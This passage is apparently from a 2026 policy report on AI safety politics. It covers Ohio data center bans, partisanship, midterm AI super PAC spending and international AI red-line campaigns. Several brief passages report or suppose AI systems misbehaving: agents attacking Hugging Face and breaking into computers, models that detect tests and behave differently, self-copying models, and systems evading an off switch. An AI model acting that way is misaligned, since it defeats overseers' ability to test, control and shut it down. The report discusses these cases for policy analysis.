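| Companies build 8 of the 10 gigawatts elsewhere, on time | About 11 days |
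| Congress instead freezes all construction for a year | About a year |

Companies could easily relocate within Ohio, where they have more than 200 projects planned or under construction and only 18 communities voted. They could also leave the state. Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, admitted there were "a lot of questions about Ohio's attractiveness," according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research organisation, worries that American communities will lose investment because of the backlash and points to Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. But Google may have wanted to build there anyway, so the expansion is weak evidence that American opposition is pushing data centers abroad.

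Companies might also build smaller data centers. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts. Some of those would fit under a 25-megawatt limit. Such sites are suitable for answering customers' questions, but training one large model across many of them is harder because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

Even a shortage of computing power might not slow the most dangerous work. A developer short of chips can limit customers' use of its existing models before it delays its next one. Lost sales would eventually leave less money for training, but a company that thinks it is in a race may accept that for a while.

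Electricity is a tighter limit than land in some places, though companies can build their own power plants. The proposed site in Upper Sandusky included a 150-megawatt gas plant. Hawley's GRID Act, which he introduced with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require data centers to have their own power source. That could slow construction by making it more expensive, but it could also end much of the opposition, since residents whose bills stopped rising would have one less reason to object.

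### Would a delay make AI safer?

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for delay because safety research takes time. A national freeze on new data centers could provide some of that time, but probably less than the length of the freeze. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, an essay by someone who shares the fear of superintelligence, points out that existing data centers would keep running and researchers would find better ways to use them. It estimates that a year-long freeze might delay the most advanced AI by only months.

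One reader of the essay added that a pause might let developers who were behind catch up. When construction resumed, a sudden increase in computing power could also produce dangerous systems faster than researchers could study them. The delay would therefore help much more if governments used it to set up testing and inspections.

The essay's other objection is that an American freeze wouldn't slow China. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, made the same point when he called a moratorium "China First." Sanders's bill is meant to limit relocation by banning exports of computing hardware to countries without similar laws. The ban would make it harder for an American company to move its chips to Malaysia, but it wouldn't stop China from using its own. If computing did move abroad, American officials would find it harder to inspect the data centers, even if they could still regulate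 the companies that owned them.

A moratorium campaign could help AI safety without changing the amount of computing power. According to the essay, the best outcome would be a bill that made a pause respectable in Washington but didn't become law. The essay also warns that people may associate AI safety with exaggerated claims about water and with left-wing populism. Advocates can reduce that risk by campaigning on electricity costs and public consent, and by raising water use only where a town is short of water.

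Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which scrutinises the executive branch, is less sympathetic to such worries. In *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, Hauser (2026) argues that people who truly fear extinction should accept some sacrifices to prevent it, just as firefighters may knock down part of a building to contain a fire. The comparison works only if the sacrifice contains the danger, which a national freeze might do for a time but a ban in one Ohio town can't.

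Some environmental campaigners have already taken up AI safety. In Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, allies of Food & Water Watch also called for a ban on superintelligence. After the election, Schlosberg and Jones (2026) published *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* on the group's website. So popular causes don't always displace safety goals. But these are professional campaigners, and Understanding AI warns that residents who stop a local project may lose interest in the larger questions about AI.

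### Who loses if construction stops?

Construction unions have more to lose from a moratorium than from rules on testing AI models. Their members need a new project each time they finish a building, so a freeze threatens their next job even if it leaves current projects alone. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez tried to address this by making union labor on data centers one of the conditions for ending the freeze, according to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*. A union would still have to give up work now for a promise of better terms later.

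The industry cites these jobs in its defense. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce claims that data centers supported 69,600 jobs in the state in 2025, including construction. The chamber has an interest in a high number, but builders can want the work even if they doubt the figure. The AFL-CIO includes construction unions, so AI safety advocates who campaign for a moratorium could strain relations with a federation that supports them on liability and whistleblowers.

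Local governments want the revenue from data centers. Trenton told residents that its data centers would fund a one-year suspension of the city's general fund property tax, millions of dollars for schools, and a 30% discount on YMCA memberships. Four in five voters still chose the ban. In Piqua, voters recalled three commissioners after the city approved a data center for Meta. Other officials may now hesitate to support a project, but those with shrinking school budgets will still be tempted.

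Towns can agree that the choice should be theirs whether or not they want data centers. In October 2026, *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the new group's first task was to stop states from blocking AI data centers. If the group asks Congress to override local decisions, opponents of data centers will have a direct reason to join AI safety advocates against federal preemption.

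Disclosure may be the easiest demand for residents, construction workers and AI safety advocates to share. The GRID Act would make data centers publish their current and expected use of utilities. Residents could see what a project might do to their bills, and construction workers wouldn't lose any work. Because training a leading model takes so much electricity, the same figures would help officials identify which sites are large enough to train one.

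## Can AI safety stay bipartisan?

Some Ohio towns voted against data centers by majorities of around 80%, which must have included voters of both parties. But the politicians who campaigned on the issue and won in November 2026 were mostly Democrats. If AI regulation becomes a Democratic cause, AI safety advocates could get strong laws in Democratic states but nothing that needs Republican votes in Congress. American climate policy went roughly this way, though Democratic and Republican voters once hardly differed on climate.

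### How climate change became partisan

Republicans and Democrats held similar beliefs about climate change before 1997, when governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol to limit greenhouse gases. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) used Gallup polls to measure how far they later moved apart. In 2001, 60% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans believed that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2010, the figures were 70% and 29%, widening the gap from 11 points to 41.

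McCright and Dunlap blame organised opposition for the partisan split over climate change. From the early 1990s, conservative think tanks, some funded by oil and coal companies, promoted a few scientists who disputed the evidence for climate change. Reporters who thought objectivity meant quoting both sides gave these scientists more attention than their standing deserved. Republican leaders took up their claims after winning Congress in 1994, and many voters followed the politicians they trusted. When a politician or other prominent figure signals a position to the public, political scientists call the signal an elite cue.

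The partisan gap was wider among college graduates. Over the decade, 79% of Democrats with a college degree believed warming had begun, compared with 59% of those without one. Among Republicans, the difference was only five points. Republicans who said they understood the subject very well were less likely to believe this than other Republicans.

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republican voters became sceptical of climate change mainly in reaction to Democrats. They compared nearly 200 polls with news coverage and found that climate scepticism rose and fell with cues from party leaders, especially Democratic ones. In their experiment with 3,000 Americans, Republicans became more sceptical after seeing Democratic politicians endorse climate science. Their summary for the Breakthrough Institute, *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, adds that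 people who denied climate science appeared in no more than a quarter of climate news articles. Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, appeared in more than half of Fox News's climate stories in 2007, the year after his documentary came out.

Both explanations could be right. Merkley and Stecula accept that the industry's campaign may have influenced Republican politicians even if it rarely reached voters. The timing of polls and news stories can't fully show whether Democrats drove Republicans away or just talked more as the dispute grew. The experiment supports the first possibility.

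The partisan split over climate change wasn't inevitable. Tesler's 2017 paper *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* found that conservatives doubted global warming largely because of what prominent people said about it, whereas their doubts about evolution had other causes. Guber's 2013 paper *A Cooling Climate for Change* compared polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and concluded that voters divide by party only as they learn where their leaders stand. An issue may therefore look bipartisan only because most people haven't heard their party's position yet.

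### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

| Condition | Climate change | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-funded opposition | Mostly worked through conservative groups | Supports candidates in both parties |
| Party leaders against regulation | Republican leaders in Congress from the mid-1990s | Trump, though some Republican governors and legislators disagree |
| Prominent advocates from one party | Gore and other Democrats | Increasingly Democrats, but also Steve Bannon and Ron DeSantis |
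| Agreement among experts | Strong | Weak on extinction |
| Gap between the parties' voters | 41 points by 2010 | Almost none on general concern in 2025 |

AI regulation still has more Republican support than climate policy had by 2010. In June 2026, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before. Illinois legislators almost unanimously passed a bill requiring audits of frontier developers.

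AI could be harder to keep out of party politics than climate change because experts disagree more about it, and voters who hear experts disagree have more reason to rely on their party. Reporters who gave both sides of climate science equal weight misled readers about the evidence, but equal weight may accurately reflect the debate over whether AI could cause human extinction.

### What do voters of each party want?

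In a Pew Research Center poll released in November 2025, nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The share was about half in each party, and only about 10% were more excited than concerned (Blaze Media, *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms*).

Support for regulation is broader than that. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum cited 80% support for AI rules. That figure comes from a September 2025 Gallup poll, which asked about rules for "AI safety and data security." The wording covers data theft as well as loss of control over AI, so the result doesn't show how many people wanted limits on frontier models. A Future of Life Institute poll also suggests broad support, since most Trump voters preferred controls to fast development, but the institute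 was promoting its own declaration.

There is less evidence about which party voters trust on AI. Rob Flaherty co-founded Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that spent $6.5 million in the midterms supporting candidates who favoured more regulation. In *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*, Riccardi reports Flaherty's view that trust was a "jump ball" at the start of the campaign and that Democrats now lead. Flaherty has an interest in saying so, and Riccardi gives no polling figures.

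The Cato Institute reports that in exit polls in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi, voters who called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor were more likely to have chosen the Democrat. The issue may have won Democrats those votes, or people who already supported Democrats may have heard more about it from their candidates. The second would be an early sign of the sorting Guber describes.

AI is also a low priority for most voters. In an October 2026 New York Times/Siena poll, fewer than 1% of voters called AI and data centers the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Gallup found that voters ranked the subject tenth out of 11, ahead of only climate change. But 55% of Ohio voters and 57% of Texas voters told exit pollsters that it was a crucial or major factor. These results are compatible because voters can consider several issues major but only one the most important.

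It's harder to say how opinion has changed. By Election Day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to the NBC exit poll that NDTV Profit cites. That doesn't establish a rise from the half of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited, because the two polls asked different questions of different groups. Measuring a trend would require asking Republicans and Democrats the same question every year, as Gallup did on climate change.

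### A Republican bill in Utah

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who once worked in sales at Google, wrote HB 286, a frontier AI bill much like California's SB 53. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days, and allowed whistleblowers to sue. It would also have required child-protection plans for widely used chatbots, which gave conservative legislators a familiar reason to support it. A House committee approved the bill without dissent.

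On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable." Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill died in the Senate. In June's state Senate primary, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator by 69.5% to 30.5%.

Utah Republicans may have voted for him because they liked his work on data rights or disliked his opponent, so the primary doesn't show that they wanted his AI bill. But defying the White House on AI didn't ruin his standing with the Republican voters most likely to follow Trump's lead. The letter seems to have influenced legislators, who had other business with the administration, much more than voters.

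One state race is too little evidence to tell how Republicans elsewhere would react, and Trump may not have said much to Utah voters about the bill. If he attacked a Republican supporter of AI regulation by name at rallies, the result could be different.

### The money in the midterms

Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC network, copied the cryptocurrency industry's method of raising a huge sum, spending it against a few opponents and supporting friendly candidates in both parties. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Carson leads Public First's super PAC for Democrats and Stewart leads the one for Republicans, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

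Public First's nonprofit arm had raised more than $80 million by June 30, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). By then, Anthropic had given $20 million of its eventual $40 million.

Estimates of what each side spent differ by tens of millions of dollars. NDTV Profit reports more than $63 million for Public First, the group's own figure, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Gage uses federal records up to November 6, which show $27.9 million from the Tech Right and $44.4 million from AI Safety and the AI Populists together. The federal figures are better for comparing the two sides because both had to follow the same reporting rules, but they leave out spending on state races and on advertisements that don't support or oppose a federal candidate. By any count, Elon Musk's $445 million was far more than either side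 spent.

The two networks' best-known fight was over Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who told the AI companies on election night that he wouldn't take his "cues from either of you," according to Fortune (2026).

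Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" for AI safety. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that politicians feared Leading the Future when it entered the race but were no longer very afraid of it afterwards, according to an article on Encode AI's website. Both men were on the losing side and had reason to find something good in the result. Still, Leading the Future did later lose support from Greg Brockman and from Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, who said he wouldn't give again. But Public First lost a race about its own issue despite spending nearly twice as much as its opponent.

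Both networks then mostly withdrew. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that found the networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

| Group | Result | What the total leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled | Most ran in safe seats, and it lost all three competitive general elections it chose |
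| Public First | 10 of its 17 candidates won | In November its Democrats won, but most of its Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together | All six candidates it opposed lost | All six were Republicans |
| Guardrails Alliance | All five candidates it opposed lost | Four were Republicans |

Groups can easily get a high success rate by choosing safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that super PACs for AI and cryptocurrency won all their safe races, but most of the money they spent on competitive races backed losers. Gage counts the last two groups' results as "11 for 11", but both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they had ten separate targets.

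### How much of this was AI?

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and won Senate races in five states that Trump carried by double digits in 2024. The Nation's *8 Takeaways From Progressives’ Biggest Night in a Generation* credits causes unrelated to AI, including foreign policy and Republican redistricting that backfired. Nine of the ten candidates Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance opposed were Republicans, and many would probably have lost anyway. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, was a California Democrat, so a national swing against Republicans doesn't explain his defeat.

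Republicans who favoured regulation didn't do noticeably better than those who took the industry's money, as they should have if that money had been decisive. The Republicans who lost with Public First's backing included Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida, while Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. The Alliance for a Better Future backed Republicans in Senate races in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, and all three lost. Gage classes the alliance as pro-AI, although the alliance's own documents call for regulation. Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

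Singer's race is the most useful comparison. Public First supported him, while Leading the Future had supported his Democratic opponent, Jared Moskowitz, in the primaries. Moskowitz won. In that district, the right party label seems to have mattered more than the AI safety movement's support.

South Carolina's Senate race is the best case for AI having affected a result. Trump won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Republican Senator Darline Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." The industry network spent $3.2 million supporting Graham according to federal records, or $4.8 million according to press reports. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* quotes Carson as saying her defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you." But the money arrived in the last weeks, when the seat already looked endangered, so it may have been a response to her weakness rather than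 a cause.

Comparing Graham with other Republicans would give a better estimate. Suppose Republican Senate candidates in similar states did 17 points worse than Trump had, while Graham did 20 points worse. AI could then explain at most about three of those 20 points, and she may have had other problems that explain those three.

Kleinman (2026), speaking for the Future of Life Institute in *The pro-human movement is winning*, says that voters in "both ruby red and navy blue states" embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI. Several Democrats did win in Republican states with that message. A Democrat's win in South Carolina shows that the message can succeed in a Republican state, but it doesn't show that Republican politicians are adopting it.

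### One party or both?

Tomorrow Together wants Democrats to own the issue. After the election it announced a research project on how to talk to voters about AI, with an initial budget of $1.1 million. Its other co-founder, Karthik Ganapathy, said of the Republicans, "I'd rather be us than them." His view has some merit, because a party that wins votes on an issue has a reason to act on it, and Democrats now control both chambers and most governorships. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law, will both enter the House with help from Public First.

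A Democratic majority still can't pass most federal laws alone. Ordinary bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Democrats fell short. Trump can also veto bills, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, cited the 60 votes as a reason for regulators to seek "a broad coalition." His employer benefits when bills stall or are weakened, but he is right about the threshold. Until at least January 2029, a strong federal law on frontier AI will need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

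A law written by Democrats wouldn't necessarily be strong. Leading the Future also supported Democrats, including Jimmy Panetta of California, who emphasised that federal legislation should preserve innovation, and Ben McAdams of Utah, who called for "federal guardrails." Democrats who campaign against technology billionaires could still disagree about whether to audit frontier developers.

Carson wants to keep working with both parties and told Politico that AI safety would be a test for politicians from both in 2028. In July 2026, Public First Action announced $15 million to support a dozen Republican members of Congress, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). The November results make that approach look expensive, but the problem may have been Public First's choice of races rather than party. Three of the four Republicans named above who lost with its support ran in Texas and Florida,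 where Republicans had redrawn districts and then did worse than they expected.

Some conservatives have also moved toward regulation. Both networks advertised for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who came out in favour of state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose. Governor DeSantis has distanced himself from Trump on AI, Senator Hawley has asked Republicans to act on data centers, and the Republican governors Cox and Braun helped lead the council that endorsed independent reviews of advanced models. The Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said after the election that the message of beating China "did not resonate at all" in places where it needed to. Republicans hoping to run in 2028 might conclude that supporting AI regulation would help them.

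Advocates can't stop Democrats from campaigning on AI, and they probably shouldn't try, because campaigning gives other politicians a reason to care. But if Merkley and Stecula are right, each prominent Democrat who adopts the cause may make some Republicans suspicious of it. Advocates could reduce the damage by having Republicans such as Fiefia and Stewart make the case to Republican voters. Groups that attack the industry's allies could also spare Republicans who vote for binding rules, because Republicans who are attacked either way have less to gain from supporting those rules.

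Safety groups may do better supporting Republicans in primaries than in swing districts. All the candidates Public First Action supported except Bores had won as of the summer, according to CNBC. A Republican who wins a primary in a safe seat, as Fiefia did, is also much less likely to lose the general election in a Democratic wave.

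## What have international campaigns for AI red lines achieved?

Even a strong American law wouldn't bind developers in other countries, so some AI safety advocates want governments to agree on red lines. A red line prohibits a use or behaviour of AI regardless of the benefit. A rule that lets a company release a risky model after taking reasonable care isn't a red line, because the company can still weigh the risk against the profit.

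Since 2025, campaigners have collected tens of thousands of signatures, and the head of the United Nations has adopted the phrase "red lines". But governments have not agreed on the enforceable international bans the campaigners asked for.

### Which red lines could anyone check?

The main campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, gives examples on its website of things people should never do with AI and things AI systems should never be able to do. Some of these prohibitions would be much easier to verify than others.

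| Possible red line | How an outsider could check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that pose as people | Talk to the chatbot and ask | Fake accounts that criminals run |
| Models that copy themselves without permission | Let the model try inside a sealed network | A model that recognises the test and behaves differently |
| Systems that nobody can switch off | Tell the developer to shut one down, and watch | Stolen or downloaded copies |
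| AI that decides whether to launch nuclear weapons | Almost no way, because command systems are secret | Nearly everything |

The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. They may have found this easy to accept partly because neither had to allow inspections by the other.

Even a testable red line needs a threshold for what counts as a violation. Suppose governments forbid the release of any model that can copy itself to another computer without permission, and a new model succeeds in two of 100 tests in a sealed network. One government might call that a violation, while another might call it a fault that the developer can fix. A score of zero wouldn't settle the matter either. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told delegates in July 2026 that frontier models can tell when someone is testing them, according to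 dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*.

### The Global Call

The Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the Global Call at the UN on September 22, 2025, according to a press release from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA, 2025). CeSIA manages the campaign with The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. More than 90 organisations and more than 300 prominent people have signed the call, including former presidents of Colombia and Ireland and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories want governments to agree on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

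The campaign endorses no particular prohibition and leaves scientists and diplomats to define the red lines. A critic on a forum that AI safety advocates use objected that the central question was what the lines were. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs CeSIA, pointed to the examples on the website but conceded that some red lines are useless and that a few might even do harm. A reader of the launch post, *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, was disappointed that the text didn't mention extinction. Leaving out extinction and specific prohibitions probably made it easier for former ministers and company staff to sign, but diplomats can't tell from the list of signatories which prohibitions any of them would support.

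The organisers' plan was more modest than their demand. They hoped that the February 2026 AI summit in India would endorse a first set of red lines and that a UN meeting in July would define more. By December, they wanted either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states starting to negotiate a treaty. An enforceable agreement would have come later.

### How far have governments come?

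On September 21, 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint statement with leaders from 18 other countries and the European Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help verify them and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Such a threshold is much weaker than a red line, because crossing it wouldn't require any developer to stop. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement also doesn't specify the thresholds.

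French President Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and AI companies for a second declaration on November 9. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Developers promised to disclose known risks, set up ways to shut down their models and let qualified outsiders evaluate them, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Governments promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

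The promise about shutdowns comes closest to a red line, but a company can install an off switch and still build a system that learns to evade it. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or penalties in the French announcement. CeSIA thought the declaration lacked effective enforcement, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

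On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados ended a summit in Bridgetown by appealing for a common framework on AI risks within a year. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes this as a political appeal, not an agreement. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. So less than six weeks before the Global Call's deadline, Guterres was asking for something weaker than the Call had sought, and by a later date.

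Support for these texts is growing. By the Bridgetown summit, 32 states and the European Commission had backed the Norwegian and Finnish statement, and the number of states backing the Paris declaration had risen from six to 17. But prohibitions take longer to negotiate. Shortly before the summit, governments extended until 2028 their separate talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, one of the Global Call's examples.

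### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published on October 22, 2025, is more specific than the Global Call because it demands a single prohibition, on developing superintelligence. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* says the prohibition could be lifted once there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in." Because both conditions might be met, the prohibition isn't strictly a red line. It is still stricter than the six-month pause the institute requested in 2023, because it would last until people who wanted superintelligence had made their case, rather than end on a set date. A signatory emphasised this difference in Asia Times.

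The first signatories of the call to ban superintelligence included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The list later grew to more than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The center belongs to the same movement, but the range of signatories supports its claim, since few other causes have attracted both Bannon and Prince Harry.

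The statement has most clearly influenced what other people ask for. The Pro-Human declaration repeated its demand in March 2026 with nearly the same conditions, and Senator Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence that September. Governments have been much less receptive. Neither the Norwegian and Finnish statement nor the Paris declaration would prohibit superintelligence. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would "encourage it, not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

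A government enforcing the ban would also have to decide what to forbid. Inspectors can't test for superintelligence before it exists, so a law would probably have to limit something they can measure, such as the computing power used to train a model. The signatories haven't agreed on a limit. They also didn't specify which public has to accept the technology, so American voters might approve a system that people in Kenya never had a chance to discuss.

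### Attendance, wording and commitments

Civil-society groups have won seats at international meetings and some influence over the language, but hardly any binding commitments. At the India summit, for example, Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, report 600,000 participants, but also complaints that companies had captured the event and that organisers had physically excluded civil society. Amnesty International's *Global/India* (2026) said the involvement of civil society and affected communities was "woefully absent from the start." Some groups did take part, including the Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights and technology and co-hosted one of the largest official satellite events, according to its *On the eve of the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). However, taking part in a satellite event doesn't give a group any say over the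 final declaration.

That declaration contained no red lines. It proposed a shared collection of safety tools and a charter on access to AI, both "voluntary and non-binding", according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that 89 countries and the European Union eventually endorsed it.

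The United States signed, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said at the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI." Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reports that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, thought American support showed that the industry had approved the agenda. The United States had refused to sign the previous summit's declaration, so its signature suggests that this one required very little of it. The AI researcher Stuart Russell was more positive, calling the commitments "not completely inconsequential," and wanted countries to turn them into binding law.

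Higher attendance at AI summits hasn't led to stronger commitments. Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* argues that the first summit, held in Britain in 2023, was exclusive but came closest to concrete government commitments. Later summits probably achieved less because their hosts chose broader agendas and the American government changed, not because they were larger.

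Campaigners have done somewhat better at the UN. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). The 40-member panel assesses the evidence for governments but can't make rules. In its preliminary report in July 2026, the panel warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Bengio, its co-chair, had signed the Global Call, so an advocate of red lines helps lead the panel.

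Guterres named red lines as one of his four priorities at the first Dialogue, in Geneva that month, according to IISD (2026), a research institute that covers UN meetings. He spoke a few days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so he wasn't responding to that incident. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) describes a civil-society meeting in the same city two days later, where 180 people discussed red lines and other subjects. Outside experts had hoped for more from the Dialogue. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed a roadmap that included a common way to test frontier models. In November, Guterres was still asking governments for something similar.

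### Who is represented?

The Global Call's signatories include Gambia Participates, the Center for Media Research in Nepal and a foundation named after the Colombian novelist Gabriel García Márquez. But CeSIA and The Future Society run the campaign, and many of its best-known signatories work at American or European institutions. The first signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish statement included the presidents of Kenya and South Africa but nobody from Latin America.

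Groups from these regions may agree that AI is dangerous and still have other priorities. A union of data labelers would probably ask for fair pay before a ban on self-copying models. The AI Now Institute (2026) complains that formal commitments from AI summits focus on future risks from the most advanced systems and cover labor and competition much less. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the General Assembly in September that a few companies were promoting a race with "no ethical boundaries." He was mainly attacking the concentration of power, though an AI safety advocate might have said the same thing about the race.

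Access to AI can also be a safety issue. High-income countries have 500 computer security response teams, while low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that Gill cited. An AI agent that escaped in California could do a lot of damage in a country without such a team. Models also perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to Vukosi Marivate, a South African member of the UN panel. A developer that tested its safeguards only in English might not know how the same model answers a dangerous question in Yoruba.

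Mottley understands loss of control partly as a problem of sovereignty. She wants buyers such as Barbados to have an off-switch for their AI, and laboratories to pay if one of their agents hacks a Barbadian bank. AI safety advocates could support both demands. Countries that hope to catch up are less likely to accept limits on training, which could lock in the lead of countries that already have frontier developers. The Norwegian and Finnish statement promises not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, but the money to close it is still missing. Guterres wants about $3 billion for a global AI fund, and the Bridgetown appeal named no donors.

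Chinese supporters of red lines can't publicly pressure their government as PauseAI and ControlAI do in the West. The Chinese signatories of the Global Call are mostly research institutes and scholars, such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, though the AI company Z.ai also signed. These signatories may be able to advise officials privately, which could be more effective than protesting. But outsiders can't see whether officials listen, and the signatures aren't evidence of government consent or a popular movement.

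### Do long lists of names move governments?

A broad list of signatories can make an unusual proposal respectable. A foreign minister who wants to discuss limits on AI can cite Nobel laureates and former presidents instead of an activist group. Gill counted 135 world leaders who raised concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. The Norwegian and Finnish statement cites warnings from leading scientists, which is some evidence that campaigners were heard. But before that, it mentions AI systems that broke into real computers, and those incidents might have prompted the statement without any campaign.

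The campaigners sometimes overstate how much support they have. The Global Call's website lists Vice President JD Vance among political leaders who have backed binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with what Kratsios and Trump have said.

Critics worry that such declarations can replace rulemaking. The AI Now Institute warns that voluntary arrangements create "the illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. Responding to the Norwegian and Finnish statement, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil-rights group, said that a world treaty would take years, but that the European Union and the United States could enforce existing laws now, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. His objection is stronger for harms that existing law covers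 than for a model that breaks no law until it escapes.

The Global Call's examples of red lines include a ban on the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, but Pachocki's signature did not bind OpenAI.

The 32 states behind the Norwegian and Finnish statement could start negotiating without the United States or China, as smaller countries did with the landmine and nuclear-ban treaties. Campaigners could ask them to begin with one red line, such as a ban on releasing models that can copy themselves without permission. Each government would then have to decide which test to trust, how many failures to tolerate and what to do about a company that broke the ban.

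## What do campaigns on nuclear weapons, the environment and tobacco show?

Earlier movements also had to unite people with different fears and then decide what to accept from governments and companies. Four are old enough that historians and political scientists have studied their results, though scholars still disagree about what caused those results.

### The nuclear freeze

In the late 1970s, American peace groups were asking the United States to stop building nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, told them in December 1979 that most Americans would agree if the Soviet Union had to stop too. Her proposal that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons became the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign. The proposal was harder to dismiss as surrender because it bound both sides. A pause on advanced AI that also bound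 China would answer the same objection.

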